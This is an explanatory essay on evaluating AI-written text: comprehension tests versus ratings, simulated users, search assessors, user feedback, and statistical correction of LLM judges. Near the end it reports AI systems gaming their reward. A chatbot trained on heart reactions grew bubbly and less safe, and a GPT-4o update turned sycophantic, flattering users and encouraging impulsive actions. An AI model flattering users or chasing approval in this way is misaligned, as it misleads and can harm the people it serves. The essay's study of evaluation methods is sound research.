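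An unfair choice of questions can't easily explain why the AI text won in the Google and *RELAY* experiments, though it might explain part of why GPT-4 lost in the study by Guo and colleagues. The Google researchers wrote or edited their questions without seeing the simplified texts, so any bias in the questions would have favoured the originals. In *RELAY*, every question had to be answerable from the plain-language summary alone, and doctors or other medical annotators chose the final questions before anyone saw a personalised summary.

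Readers' responses also depend on how much they already know. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, each with about 200 people, using summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest version. People who knew more didn't benefit from the simpler text and were more likely to skip parts of it, most often the part about the study's limitations. They still found the simple summaries as engaging as the complex ones, so their engagement ratings didn't show that they had missed anything.

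One group of lay readers can rate a text highly while another rates it poorly. A newly diagnosed patient may need the plainest version, while one who has had the illness for ten years may skim that version and miss a new warning. If a developer pools their ratings, the result depends on how many patients of each kind took part.

### Good averages from poor individual judges

In the three experiments where readers understood the AI text better, they also rated it higher on average. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the ratings did not reflect a real difference, but they didn't significantly favor the worse version either. In these experiments, average ratings from the intended readers were therefore a fairly good guide to which version was better, even though individuals are poor judges of their own understanding.

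*RELAY* shows how both can be true. Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, by 0.17 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale. But readers who gave higher ratings did not score noticeably higher on the comprehension test, and every correlation between ratings and comprehension was between −0.08 and 0.08. With only 50 people, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.35, so this result doesn't contradict the meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues.

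Suppose a new version of the antibiotic leaflet has a friendlier tone and also spells out the two hours. The tone raises almost every patient's rating by half a point, and the added detail helps more patients get the time right. Average ratings and comprehension are both higher for the new leaflet, even if the patients who liked it most understood no more than the rest. If the hospital changed only the tone, ratings would rise by the same half point, but nobody would understand the leaflet any better.

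Agreement in one comparison is therefore weak evidence that ratings will work in the next. The evidence is even weaker if the developer trains a model on the ratings, because a change in tone alone can raise the model's reward. Tone and clarity probably improved together in the court summaries, and they often will when versions differ greatly in difficulty. There is less reason to expect this when comparing two polished replies from the same chatbot.

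### From reading an answer to getting one

Most people in these experiments received a finished text about a fixed source. Chatbot users have to ask a question first, and the reply depends on what they type. A doctor might rightly approve the reply to "How long after a meal should I wait before taking this antibiotic?", but the patient may type only "can i take my pill now" and get a different reply.

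*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for AI models. It also had people answer some questions alone and others after a conversation with one of the models, and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer. The main analysis used a study of 650 participants, who could put the question to the chatbot however they liked.

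| | GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Models tested alone | 25 points |
| People who went straight to the chatbot | 9 points |
| People who first tried the question themselves | 5 points |

Testing GPT-4o and Llama alone identified the better model but greatly exaggerated how much better its users would do than the other model's. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Users sometimes left out part of the question, whereas a model tested alone always gets the full question. Users also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes for them to correct.

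The models' own results also poorly predicted how accurately people using them answered individual questions. Across questions, a model's accuracy on its own correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The correlation would have been around 0.9 if people had been as accurate as the model on each question. The model's accuracy correlated even less, at about 0.26, with how much people improved by using it. A formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of people working alone reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

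When the models answered alone and had to reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, their accuracy differed from that of their users by an average of 21 points. When they could write freely, as chatbots do, the difference fell to 10 points.

These results concern exam questions with definite answers, so they can't be applied directly to medical advice. But grading a chatbot's reply to a complete, carefully worded question is much like running the benchmark. An expert may judge that reply correctly and still overestimate how much people will get from the chatbot, because those people will ask in their own words.

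### When an AI plays the user

Recruiting hundreds of people for each new model is slow and expensive, so developers often have an LLM play the user instead. The LLM has to behave as a user would, and sometimes it also rates the conversation afterwards in the user's place.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. An LLM normally plays the customer. The researchers had people play the customer instead, with the same instructions and the same agent for all 165 tasks.

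The LLMs acting as customers tended to give all their details at the start, stayed polite, and seldom seemed unsure or frustrated. When the agent made a mistake, they often tried another approach without complaining. The agent succeeded more often with them than with human customers, so a developer who relied on LLM customers would overestimate the agent.

The size of the error varied between simulators. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate when working with people to its success rate when working with each LLM. The average gap was about 10 points for GPT-4o and 17 points for the newer GPT-5.1. Success rates also differed by about 8 points between separate groups of people doing the same tasks, so the best simulators were almost as accurate as a second group of people on this measure.

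The simulated users did much worse at predicting ratings. After each conversation, people answered questions on topics such as efficiency, how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again. The simulated users' answers were consistently more positive. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's ratings of how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and their overall score by 18%.

Models that did well in one role did not always do well in the other. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, behaved less like a person than the other general-purpose models in the main comparison, but its ratings were the closest to people's. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except for the GPT models. All the models Zhou and colleagues name in the main comparison predate GPT-6, so these gaps may have changed.

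Simulated users can be too well informed as well as too polite. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists earlier findings that LLMs answer questions more accurately than the people they are meant to imitate, and that LLMs playing pupils or people searching for information show a curse of knowledge. If an LLM playing a patient already has the information about the two hours, a reply that leaves it out won't mislead it.

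*SimulatorArena* (2025) tests simulated users against real people. In maths tutoring, it checks whether a simulated student gets the final answer right when the real student did, which tests understanding more directly than a rating of the tutor would. It also compares simulated ratings with human ones for single conversations, groups of conversations and whole AI systems. These levels can give different results. Errors on single conversations partly cancel out, so a simulator could rank whole systems correctly and still be no use for deciding which explanation a particular student needs.

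Training simulated users on real conversations also helps. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data and tested it on questions it had not seen. The correlation between its results and those of real users rose by 0.22 to 0.26. But this simulated user learned from people answering exam questions, so it might not behave like a patient worried about a missed dose.

The participants in these experiments were also partly acting. The researchers supplied the exam questions, and the 451 people playing customers followed a script about somebody else's flight or order. People who have lost money on a cancelled flight will probably be less patient than people paid to imagine it, so simulated users may differ from real customers even more than they differed from these participants.

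## Hired raters compared with the users of deployed systems

A hired rater doesn't know why a stranger typed a question. Search-engine companies faced this problem long before chatbots existed, because they pay assessors to judge the results of other people's searches. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured how much not knowing the reason for a query reduces accuracy.

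### Judging your own search and a stranger's

Researchers can't track down the people behind the queries in a search engine's logs, so Chouldechova and Mease asked paid assessors for their own queries. Seven times over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of assessors in the United States to look through their Google history and contribute one query they had typed for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries.

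Over the next seven weeks, the assessors took part in six experiments. They saw a query with two pages of ten results side by side, and either picked the page they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query" or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner, the assessor who had contributed it, and to five others chosen at random. Assessors were not shown which queries were their own. Owners and non-owners came from the same pool and did the same job, so the comparison isolates the effect of having made the search.

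In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease made one of the two pages by degrading Google's results, so they knew which page was better on average. For the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", for example, the worse page showed the results for the same query without "Mastercard". An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better page, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse page.

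Owners scored higher on average than strangers in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Strangers were less accurate, but on average they too favoured the better page in every experiment.

| How the worse page differed | Owners needed | Strangers needed | Reduction | Significant difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% | Yes |
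| Two high results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | 41% | Yes |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% | No |
| Result 21 moved up to fifth place, above results 15–19 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% | No |
| One word dropped from the query | 24 | 43 | 44% | Yes |

The second and third columns show how many assessors a company would need to establish that one page was better than the other. That number depends on the square of the average score:

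assessors needed = (1.96 × standard deviation / average score)².

When a change is subtle, a small gain in accuracy can therefore greatly reduce the number of assessors needed. If strangers' scores average 0.05 and owners' scores average 0.07, with the same standard deviation, a company needs only about half as many owners as strangers. The differences in the experiments were small, at most 0.049, which is about the gap that would appear if one assessor in 20 switched from no preference to the better page.

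Owners may have recognised some of the results. In three experiments the better page was Google's top ten, which they had probably seen when they first searched. But owners also did better when choosing between results 12–20 and results 42–50, where neither page resembled the original. And they had no advantage when results 11 and 12 moved up, although recognition should have helped them there too.

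The sixth experiment tested a change that Google was considering. Assessors had previously judged it fairly negatively, but measurements on live traffic, which record how people use the search engine, were much closer to neutral. In Chouldechova and Mease's comparison, strangers again disliked the change and owners were roughly neutral. A company that relied only on strangers might have rejected a harmless change. This is a single case, though, and Chouldechova and Mease concede that they can't make it convincing without revealing the change or the traffic data.

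Having assessors judge results for their own queries also has practical drawbacks. When an assessor leaves, their queries no longer have an owner. The queries assessors choose to contribute are also atypical. They contained about half as many spelling errors as a random sample of Google queries, perhaps because people picked the corrected version of a search they had first mistyped.

### Why strangers can still rank systems correctly

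*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), an earlier study, found that it hardly mattered whether the person judging documents had written the search topic. The study used material from TREC, a series of workshops in which research groups test their search systems on the same topics. The person who wrote a topic judged which documents were relevant to it, and two other people then judged a sample of the same documents.

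Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) report in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* that the judges' sets of relevant documents overlapped by only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical sets. Yet rankings of the search systems based on different judges had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.89, which means they put about 94 of every 100 pairs of systems in the same order.

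Voorhees's judges had a description of what the topic's author wanted, typically more than 80 words long, while Chouldechova and Mease's strangers had only the query. But the missing descriptions can't explain the whole difference between the studies. When Parry and colleagues repeated the test with short queries without descriptions, the overlap fell to 0.15, but the correlation between rankings was still about 0.90.

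A better explanation is that judges' errors on single documents largely cancel out over many queries, as long as the errors don't favour one system over another. Sometimes the errors do favour one system. Chouldechova and Mease describe a study by Kinney and colleagues in which general assessors judged programming and biomedical searches. Compared with experts, the general assessors gave too much weight to how prominently the query's words appeared on a page, so they would overrate a system that ranks such pages highly. Parry and colleagues also found that some systems, including ones built on LLMs, dropped substantially under the new judgments even though the overall ranking was stable.

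### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

A chatbot company can observe its users' reactions without recruiting anyone, because users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, complain, ask again or leave. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such behaviour to test how well AI models predict users' reactions. It draws on more than 70,000 interactions with a popular Chinese assistant, contributed by users who had agreed to share them.

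Users rarely gave explicit feedback. In a sample of 40,000 conversations, they clicked "dislike" in only 65, or 0.16%. Hong and colleagues therefore looked at what users did around the time they clicked "dislike" and derived rules from that behavior for spotting dissatisfaction in other conversations.

One rule flags a reply as skimmed if the user sends the next message in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply (15 seconds for a 100-character reply), or within 30 seconds if the reply is longer than 200 characters. Other rules flag typical phrases of complaint or dismissal, and a new question worded much like the last one, which suggests that the reply didn't answer the first question. An LLM then checks the flagged conversations.

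| Sign of dissatisfaction | Times found in 40,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Repeated question | 10,337 |
| Rephrased question | 4,773 |
| Skimmed reply | 756 |
| Complaint | 199 |
| Dismissal | 187 |
| Click on "dislike" | 65 |

Repeated and rephrased questions make up 93% of these signs of dissatisfaction, and they are ambiguous. A patient who asks "Can I take this with ibuprofen?" and then "Can I take this with paracetamol?" may be happy with the first answer. Someone who finds what they need in the first line of a long reply will look as if they skimmed it. The LLM check should remove some of these mistakes, but it also means an AI model helped decide which users counted as dissatisfied.

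### Predicting how users reacted

For the prediction test, Hong and colleagues used 1,000 replies that had satisfied the user and 1,000 that hadn't, according to these signals. They gave 26 LLMs the conversation up to and including the reply and asked whether the user was satisfied. They also trained their own model on about 17,000 other replies that users had explicitly liked or disliked.

Three people each judged 50 cases, half from satisfied users and half from dissatisfied users. All three had worked in customer-service call centres for more than three years, but they received no examples or training for this task. The table's figure for their accuracy on satisfied users is calculated from their other scores.

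| Judge | Correct overall | Correct on satisfied users | Correct on dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, the best LLM overall | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Model trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| Call-centre professionals | 66–74% | 56–76% | 72–76% |

The professionals averaged 69%, below the best LLMs. But they made only 150 judgments in total, so their true average could plausibly be between about 62% and 77%, and the ranking is uncertain. They recognised dissatisfied users better than any of the 26 LLMs did, and the trained model roughly matched them.

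All 26 LLMs overestimated how many users were satisfied. Half were, but Claude Opus 4.7 predicted about 64% and DeepSeek V3 predicted 94%. The model trained on feedback predicted 55%. Its overall accuracy was only two points higher than the best LLM's, mainly because training reduced the overestimate. All the models predate GPT-6, so newer ones may do better.

LLMs may have missed users' dissatisfaction because a judge that looks for mistakes will approve a correct reply that bores or annoys the reader. When Hong and colleagues had an LLM classify the unsatisfactory replies, it attributed 34% of them to wordiness and only 11% to factual errors.

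More detailed rating scales didn't help. With three standard rubrics, which score several qualities separately, LLMs recognised only 20% to 42% of the dissatisfied users. Asking the model to first infer the user's knowledge, goal and mood from clues in the conversation worked better, raising accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models.

These scores don't show how well a judge would do on ordinary traffic. Hong and colleagues kept only cases that an LLM had rated as credible and representative, which probably removed many puzzling reactions.

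### What users' corrections add

A typed remark such as "that's not what I asked" or "you forgot the two hours after lunch" provides more information than a click. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such remarks help a model improve its reply. They collected 1,000 examples from real conversations, leaving out matters of personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. A model wrote two revisions of each reply, one with the user's remark and one without it.

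Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's remark and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 53% and 26% of cases. But when a stronger LLM compared the two revisions without seeing the remark, it more often preferred the one made without the remark.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision made with the remark had fixed the problem and the other revision had not. The LLM judge chose the fixed reply in 34% of these cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. In the rest, it preferred the reply that still had the problem or called a tie. A developer who relied on this judge could conclude that revising replies with users' remarks makes them worse.

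The result for real conversations is uncertain because another LLM judged whether a problem had been fixed, and its agreement with a human annotator was poor (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a version with errors they had planted, such as a database command that deletes all users instead of only the inactive ones, and there the agreement was good (0.81). The judge chose the fixed reply in 81% of cases for Qwen but only 55% for Gemini. The judge did worst on errors that Gemini, a fairly strong model, had been unable to find without help, which suggests that LLMs miss some of the same errors and that a user's remark can help them notice these.

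Qwen fixed more of the planted errors when the feedback was more specific. It fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong (roughly what a thumbs-down conveys), 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. An LLM wrote this feedback, so real users' remarks would probably be less clear.

### Votes from a wider public

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI judgments with readers' votes on question-and-answer websites. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, because popular questions attract more votes.

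Four LLM judges predicted these rankings poorly. Claude's predictions had an average correlation of 0.18 with the real rankings, and the other three judges' average correlations were between −0.13 and 0. When Zhang and colleagues asked LLMs to write answers that would attract more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, those with more emotional appeal and memorable phrasing tended to get more votes, while those with more explicit reasoning did slightly worse.

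However, human raters disagreed with the voters. Zhang and colleagues showed 100 annotators an AI answer next to a real one and asked which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the AI answer in 60% of comparisons, although they nearly always thought the real one looked more human. People may judge differently when they compare two answers carefully than when they scroll through a website. Votes also depend on how many people saw an answer, and a joke can get more votes than an explanation. So a judge that fails to predict votes may still recognise a useful answer.

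### Few reactions, some of them careless

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta studied the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can give its replies, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. A developer who treated hearts as the opinion of all users would learn a lot about friendly chats but little about users who leave after looking up a fact, such as a medication dose.

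Users also have no obligation to judge carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that companies can't check their work as they can with hired annotators. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and some people will click on either just to continue. Cai and Li describe this with the formula

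P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2),

where p is the share of attentive people who prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If 70% of attentive people prefer A, a user with an η of 0.5 picks it 60% of the time.

They propose taking the two replies from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's replies more often, so a company can estimate each user's attentiveness from past choices and discard the choices of the least attentive users. In simulations, a model trained on the filtered choices did better than one trained on all of them. But the simulated users all shared one idea of a good answer, taken from a reward model. A real patient who consistently prefers the weaker model because it uses simpler words would look inattentive, so the filter might remove readers whose preferences the developer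 needs to know.

### Rewarding what pleases

Even attentive users rating replies to their own prompts may be swayed by presentation and reward qualities that they don't say they care about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had said which qualities mattered to them in an AI answer and then rated replies to their own prompts. The ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey hadn't asked about, as with textual measures of the qualities it had asked about.

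Han and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from real users, so it predicted this one reaction very well for whole systems.

They then used the reward model in training, alongside others for helpfulness and safety, and compared three chatbots on live users. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight by 28%. If the rate started at about one reply in 1,000, the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The chatbot became more bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

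Users' reactions can also mislead a developer about whether users understood an answer. A patient who misreads the antibiotic instructions without noticing may thank the chatbot. If the developer counts repeated questions as dissatisfaction, that would include a more careful patient who asks again about meals.

In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Many more people than had tested the update soon noticed the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

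The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the clicks.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

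The testers were judging how an assistant ought to behave, and they didn't predict users' reactions better than the users themselves did. The users' clicks showed only what people liked at the time. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and monitored early usage, users' comments and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday this evidence had led it to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

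## Recruiting the audience, testing it, or correcting the proxies

To measure what users understood, a developer has to find members of the target audience and test them, because clicks don't show understanding. If testing people on every answer is too expensive, the developer can test them on some answers and use the results to correct the proxies' judgments of the rest.

### Finding readers who don't already know

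For *RELAY*, Chan and colleagues recruited lay readers through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They accepted only fluent English speakers living in the United States who had no medical background, had taken no advanced biology courses and had never shadowed clinicians. Of 397 recruits, 128 met these conditions and completed a long questionnaire. Of those, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the last. Those 50 spent an average of 88 minutes on the study at $8 an hour, or only about $590 in total, so paying readers took less effort than finding and keeping suitable ones.

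A sample that excludes people with medical training can still differ from typical readers. Chan and colleagues also asked participants how often they needed help reading medical material and how confident they were of finding reliable health information online, and gave them one question about reducing a risk. All the participants got the risk question right, although the largest education group had no more than a high-school diploma. The researchers concluded that their sample was probably more health-literate than the American public.

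Online panels probably include few people who struggle to read, because members have to sign up on a website, follow written instructions and type their answers. In the study by Guo and colleagues, three quarters of the readers had a bachelor's degree. Quotas for schooling would help, but *RELAY* shows that people with little schooling who join a panel may still read well. A developer would do better to give recruits a short reading test, set quotas by score, and find the weakest readers through clinics or libraries.

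Readers also need screening for what they know about the subject. In *RELAY*, 83% of participants were familiar with depression but only 6% with nephritis, a kidney disease, so the same person can suit one text but not another. A few factual questions are a safer check than asking people how much they know. Participants who called themselves more familiar with a topic scored lower on the expert-written summaries, though that could be chance.

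Readers who are new to a subject learn about it quickly. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) gave 30 science and engineering students questions about recent research. The students could answer about a fifth of them beforehand, and 80% after reading one news article on each topic. Similarly, a rater who has graded replies about antibiotics for a month will know the two-hour rule as well as a nurse does. There seems to be little research on how fast hired raters learn, so nobody can say how many weeks they can work before they stop resembling the audience. A developer can let each rater see a subject only once, and can repeat the screening questions periodically to find raters who have learned too much.

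### Building the test

The developer starts by listing what a reader must be able to do after reading the text. For the antibiotic, that might be working out when to take a capsule after a meal, knowing what to do about a missed dose, and recognising an allergic reaction. Experts disagree about such lists. Chan and colleagues had three medical annotators choose four questions out of ten for each research review. On the reviews that all three annotated, their choices overlapped by 41%, so two annotators typically had two or three questions in common. Choosing the questions is also a proxy judgment about what readers need, and nurses who answer patients' phone calls could improve it.

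Next, someone writes questions that a reader can answer from the text but not without it. Soós and colleagues wrote six for each topic. Two were true-or-false, two were multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and two required an inference. They replaced any question that depended on outside knowledge or had more than one defensible answer. If the test will compare two replies, the questions should come from the list of things readers must learn, not from either reply.

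Some readers will know the answers already. Soós and colleagues therefore asked the same questions before and after reading and calculated

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A group that rises from 20% to 60% and a group that rises from 60% to 80% both have a gain of 0.5, because each has learned half of what it didn't know. Every question had an "I do not know" option. A patient who moves from "I do not know" to "three o'clock" has learned the rule, but one who moves to "straight away" has been misled. Asking the questions beforehand alerts readers to what they should look for. A developer can avoid this by giving the questions to a separate group that never sees the text.

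Multiple-choice questions can also give the answer away, since a patient who sees "three o'clock" among the options may remember a rule she would otherwise have forgotten. It helps to ask readers to write what they would do in their own words before showing them the options, much as nurses ask patients to explain instructions in teach-back. Whether readers may look back at the text should depend on how people will use it. Patients can reread a leaflet at home, but they need to remember the signs of an allergic reaction.

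Finally, each reader should get a randomly chosen version, and the people who mark written answers shouldn't know which version each reader saw. The markers also need a key, written in advance, that shows which answers are safe.

When readers are scarce, each can read several versions on different topics. Soós and colleagues compared news articles, scientific abstracts and social-media posts this way, dividing 30 topics into three blocks and the students into three groups. Each group read all three formats and each topic appeared in all three, but no student read about the same topic twice. Students scored an average of 80% after the news articles, 75% after the abstracts and 49% after the posts. They also spent 168 seconds on a news article, 92 on an abstract and 36 on a post, so a developer should record reading time as well as scores.

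### How many readers it takes

Suppose 60% of readers answer correctly with one version and 65% with another. A common standard is to recruit enough readers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If each reader answers one question about one version, the number needed per version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

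where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers.

| Shares answering correctly | Readers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 40% and 55% | about 170 |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of readers needed to detect it. Two polished replies from the same chatbot will usually fall near the top of the table.

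Asking each reader more questions reduces the number of readers needed, but less than proportionally, because a reader who gets one question right is more likely to get the others right. If one question each requires n readers per version, m questions each require n × [1 + (m − 1)c] / m, where c is the correlation between a reader's answers. With six questions and a correlation of 0.2, about 490 readers per version would be enough, instead of 1,470.

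Testing 2,940 readers for two minutes each would cost less than $800 in pay at Chan and colleagues' rate of $8 an hour. But if only a third of recruits qualify, as in *RELAY*, the developer would have to screen about 9,000 people. The result would also apply only to a single pair of texts. To compare two chatbots, the developer would have to test many topics, since a chatbot may explain antibiotics well and mortgages badly.

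### Subtracting the average error

A chatbot can produce thousands of answers, far too many to test thoroughly. Instead, the developer can have proxies rate them all, test a random sample on readers, and subtract the average gap between the two. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe it in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, it amounts to

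corrected estimate = proxies' average on everything − average of (proxy's score − reader's score) on the tested sample.

In an invented example, proxies predict what share of readers will understand each of 2,000 answers, and their predictions average 0.80. The developer picks 100 of the answers at random and tests one reader on each. Readers pass 62 of the 100 tests, a share of 0.62, but the proxies' predictions for those answers average 0.79, which is too high by 0.17. The corrected estimate for all 2,000 answers is therefore 0.80 − 0.17, or 0.63.

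The correction removed a large error in the proxies' average score, but the readers alone would have given 0.62. The proxies added only a 0.01 adjustment for the tested answers being slightly harder than the rest. With 100 readers, the estimate could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points in either direction, and the proxies reduce that uncertainty only if their scores rise and fall with the readers' results. If ρ is the correlation between the two and the correction gives the proxies the best possible weight, n tested answers give at most the precision of n / (1 − ρ²) answers tested without proxies.

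| Correlation between proxy and reader scores | What 100 tested answers are worth, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Correlations with comprehension tend to be near the top of this table. In the study by Guo and colleagues, readers' ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.10 to 0.14 with comprehension. None of the automatic scores that Soós and colleagues tried, including ratings by an LLM judge, had a rank correlation above 0.30 with what readers learned.

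Better proxies might not help much either, because whether one person passes a test depends on the person as well as the text. Suppose the share of readers who understand an answer varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points around 62%. Even a proxy who knew every share exactly would correlate at only 0.31 with single readers' results, so 100 tests combined with that proxy's ratings would give about as much information as 111 tests alone. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) made the same general point in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. Combining human judgments with the automatic scores of the time saved only 7% to 13% of the cost, partly because the human judgments were noisy.

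Testing more readers may therefore be cheaper than correcting the proxies. Chaganty and colleagues paid about 15 cents for a judgment of a summary. At that price, human ratings of 2,000 answers would cost $300. The same money would pay for more than 1,100 two-minute tests at Chan and colleagues' rate, before the cost of screening. Testing that many more readers would reduce the margin of error from nine or ten points to about three. Correcting proxies makes more sense when the proxy is an LLM that costs almost nothing, or when the readers are hard to find, such as patients with a rare disease.

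### When agreement misleads

Even when a judge usually agrees with readers, its scores still need correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge who agrees with the true results 90% of the time can still be up to 10 points too high or too low on average. They also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can at best make the tested sample as useful as one twice its size. They add that this limit applies to crowd workers as well as LLMs.

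Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that tested for differences directly on LLM judges' scores. These tests found too many differences that weren't real, and for many measures of agreement the problem was worst when judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. Arawjo recommends always correcting the scores, using at least 15 human results. As a rule of thumb, the correction is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and the judge is too poor to use if it is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). By this standard, the ratings from Guo and colleagues and from Soós and colleagues are much too poor to use.

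Subtracting the same average gap from every prediction also leaves their order unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong ranking like the one in the earlier example of the answer with abbreviations. To compare two chatbots, the developer has to measure the gap for each one separately.

The tested answers must be a random sample too. If doctors pick the answers they have doubts about, the gap on those answers may be larger or smaller than on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where earlier results determine which comparisons people judge next, but a developer who chooses freely can't use the ordinary formula.

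Subtracting a bias that nobody has measured is also risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that corrects judges for favouring long answers. In one set of machine-written summaries, humans scored the longer ones higher, and the correction lowered the judge's score for finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

### Choosing a proxy by its results

A developer can also use data from the real audience to decide which proxy to trust. Microsoft's search engine Bing had long paid crowd workers to judge search results. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company asked employees, contractors and members of the public to judge results for their own searches, at or near the time of the search. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one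 to the other. The team then chose the LLM and prompt whose judgments best matched these preferences.

| Judge | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 times |
| GPT-4 with the chosen prompt | 28% higher | One twentieth |

When Microsoft retrained part of its search engine on GPT-4's judgments, results improved as much in one step as they usually did in six months.

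The choice of prompt made a large difference, and its effects were hard to predict. Thomas and colleagues tried 42 rewordings of the same instructions on a public collection of searches. Agreement with the people who had written the search topics ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72. Having the model score a page's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and having it imitate five raters lowered it by 0.13. Telling a model to think like a patient might likewise make its judgments more or less accurate, and a developer would need data from patients to find out.

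When many prompts are tried, the best scorer may just have been lucky. Thomas and colleagues checked for this by choosing a prompt on half of the documents and testing it on the other half. In 989 of 1,000 random splits, the chosen rewording still beat the original prompt. Microsoft also has trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's judgments every week.

To apply the method to comprehension, a developer would have to replace preferences with test results. Soós and colleagues did this on a small scale when they built a simulated reader. An LLM that just answered the questions was far more accurate than the students and never chose "I do not know". Describing different kinds of reader to it made little difference. The researchers then made it take short notes, answer from the notes alone, and give a probability for every option, including "I do not know".

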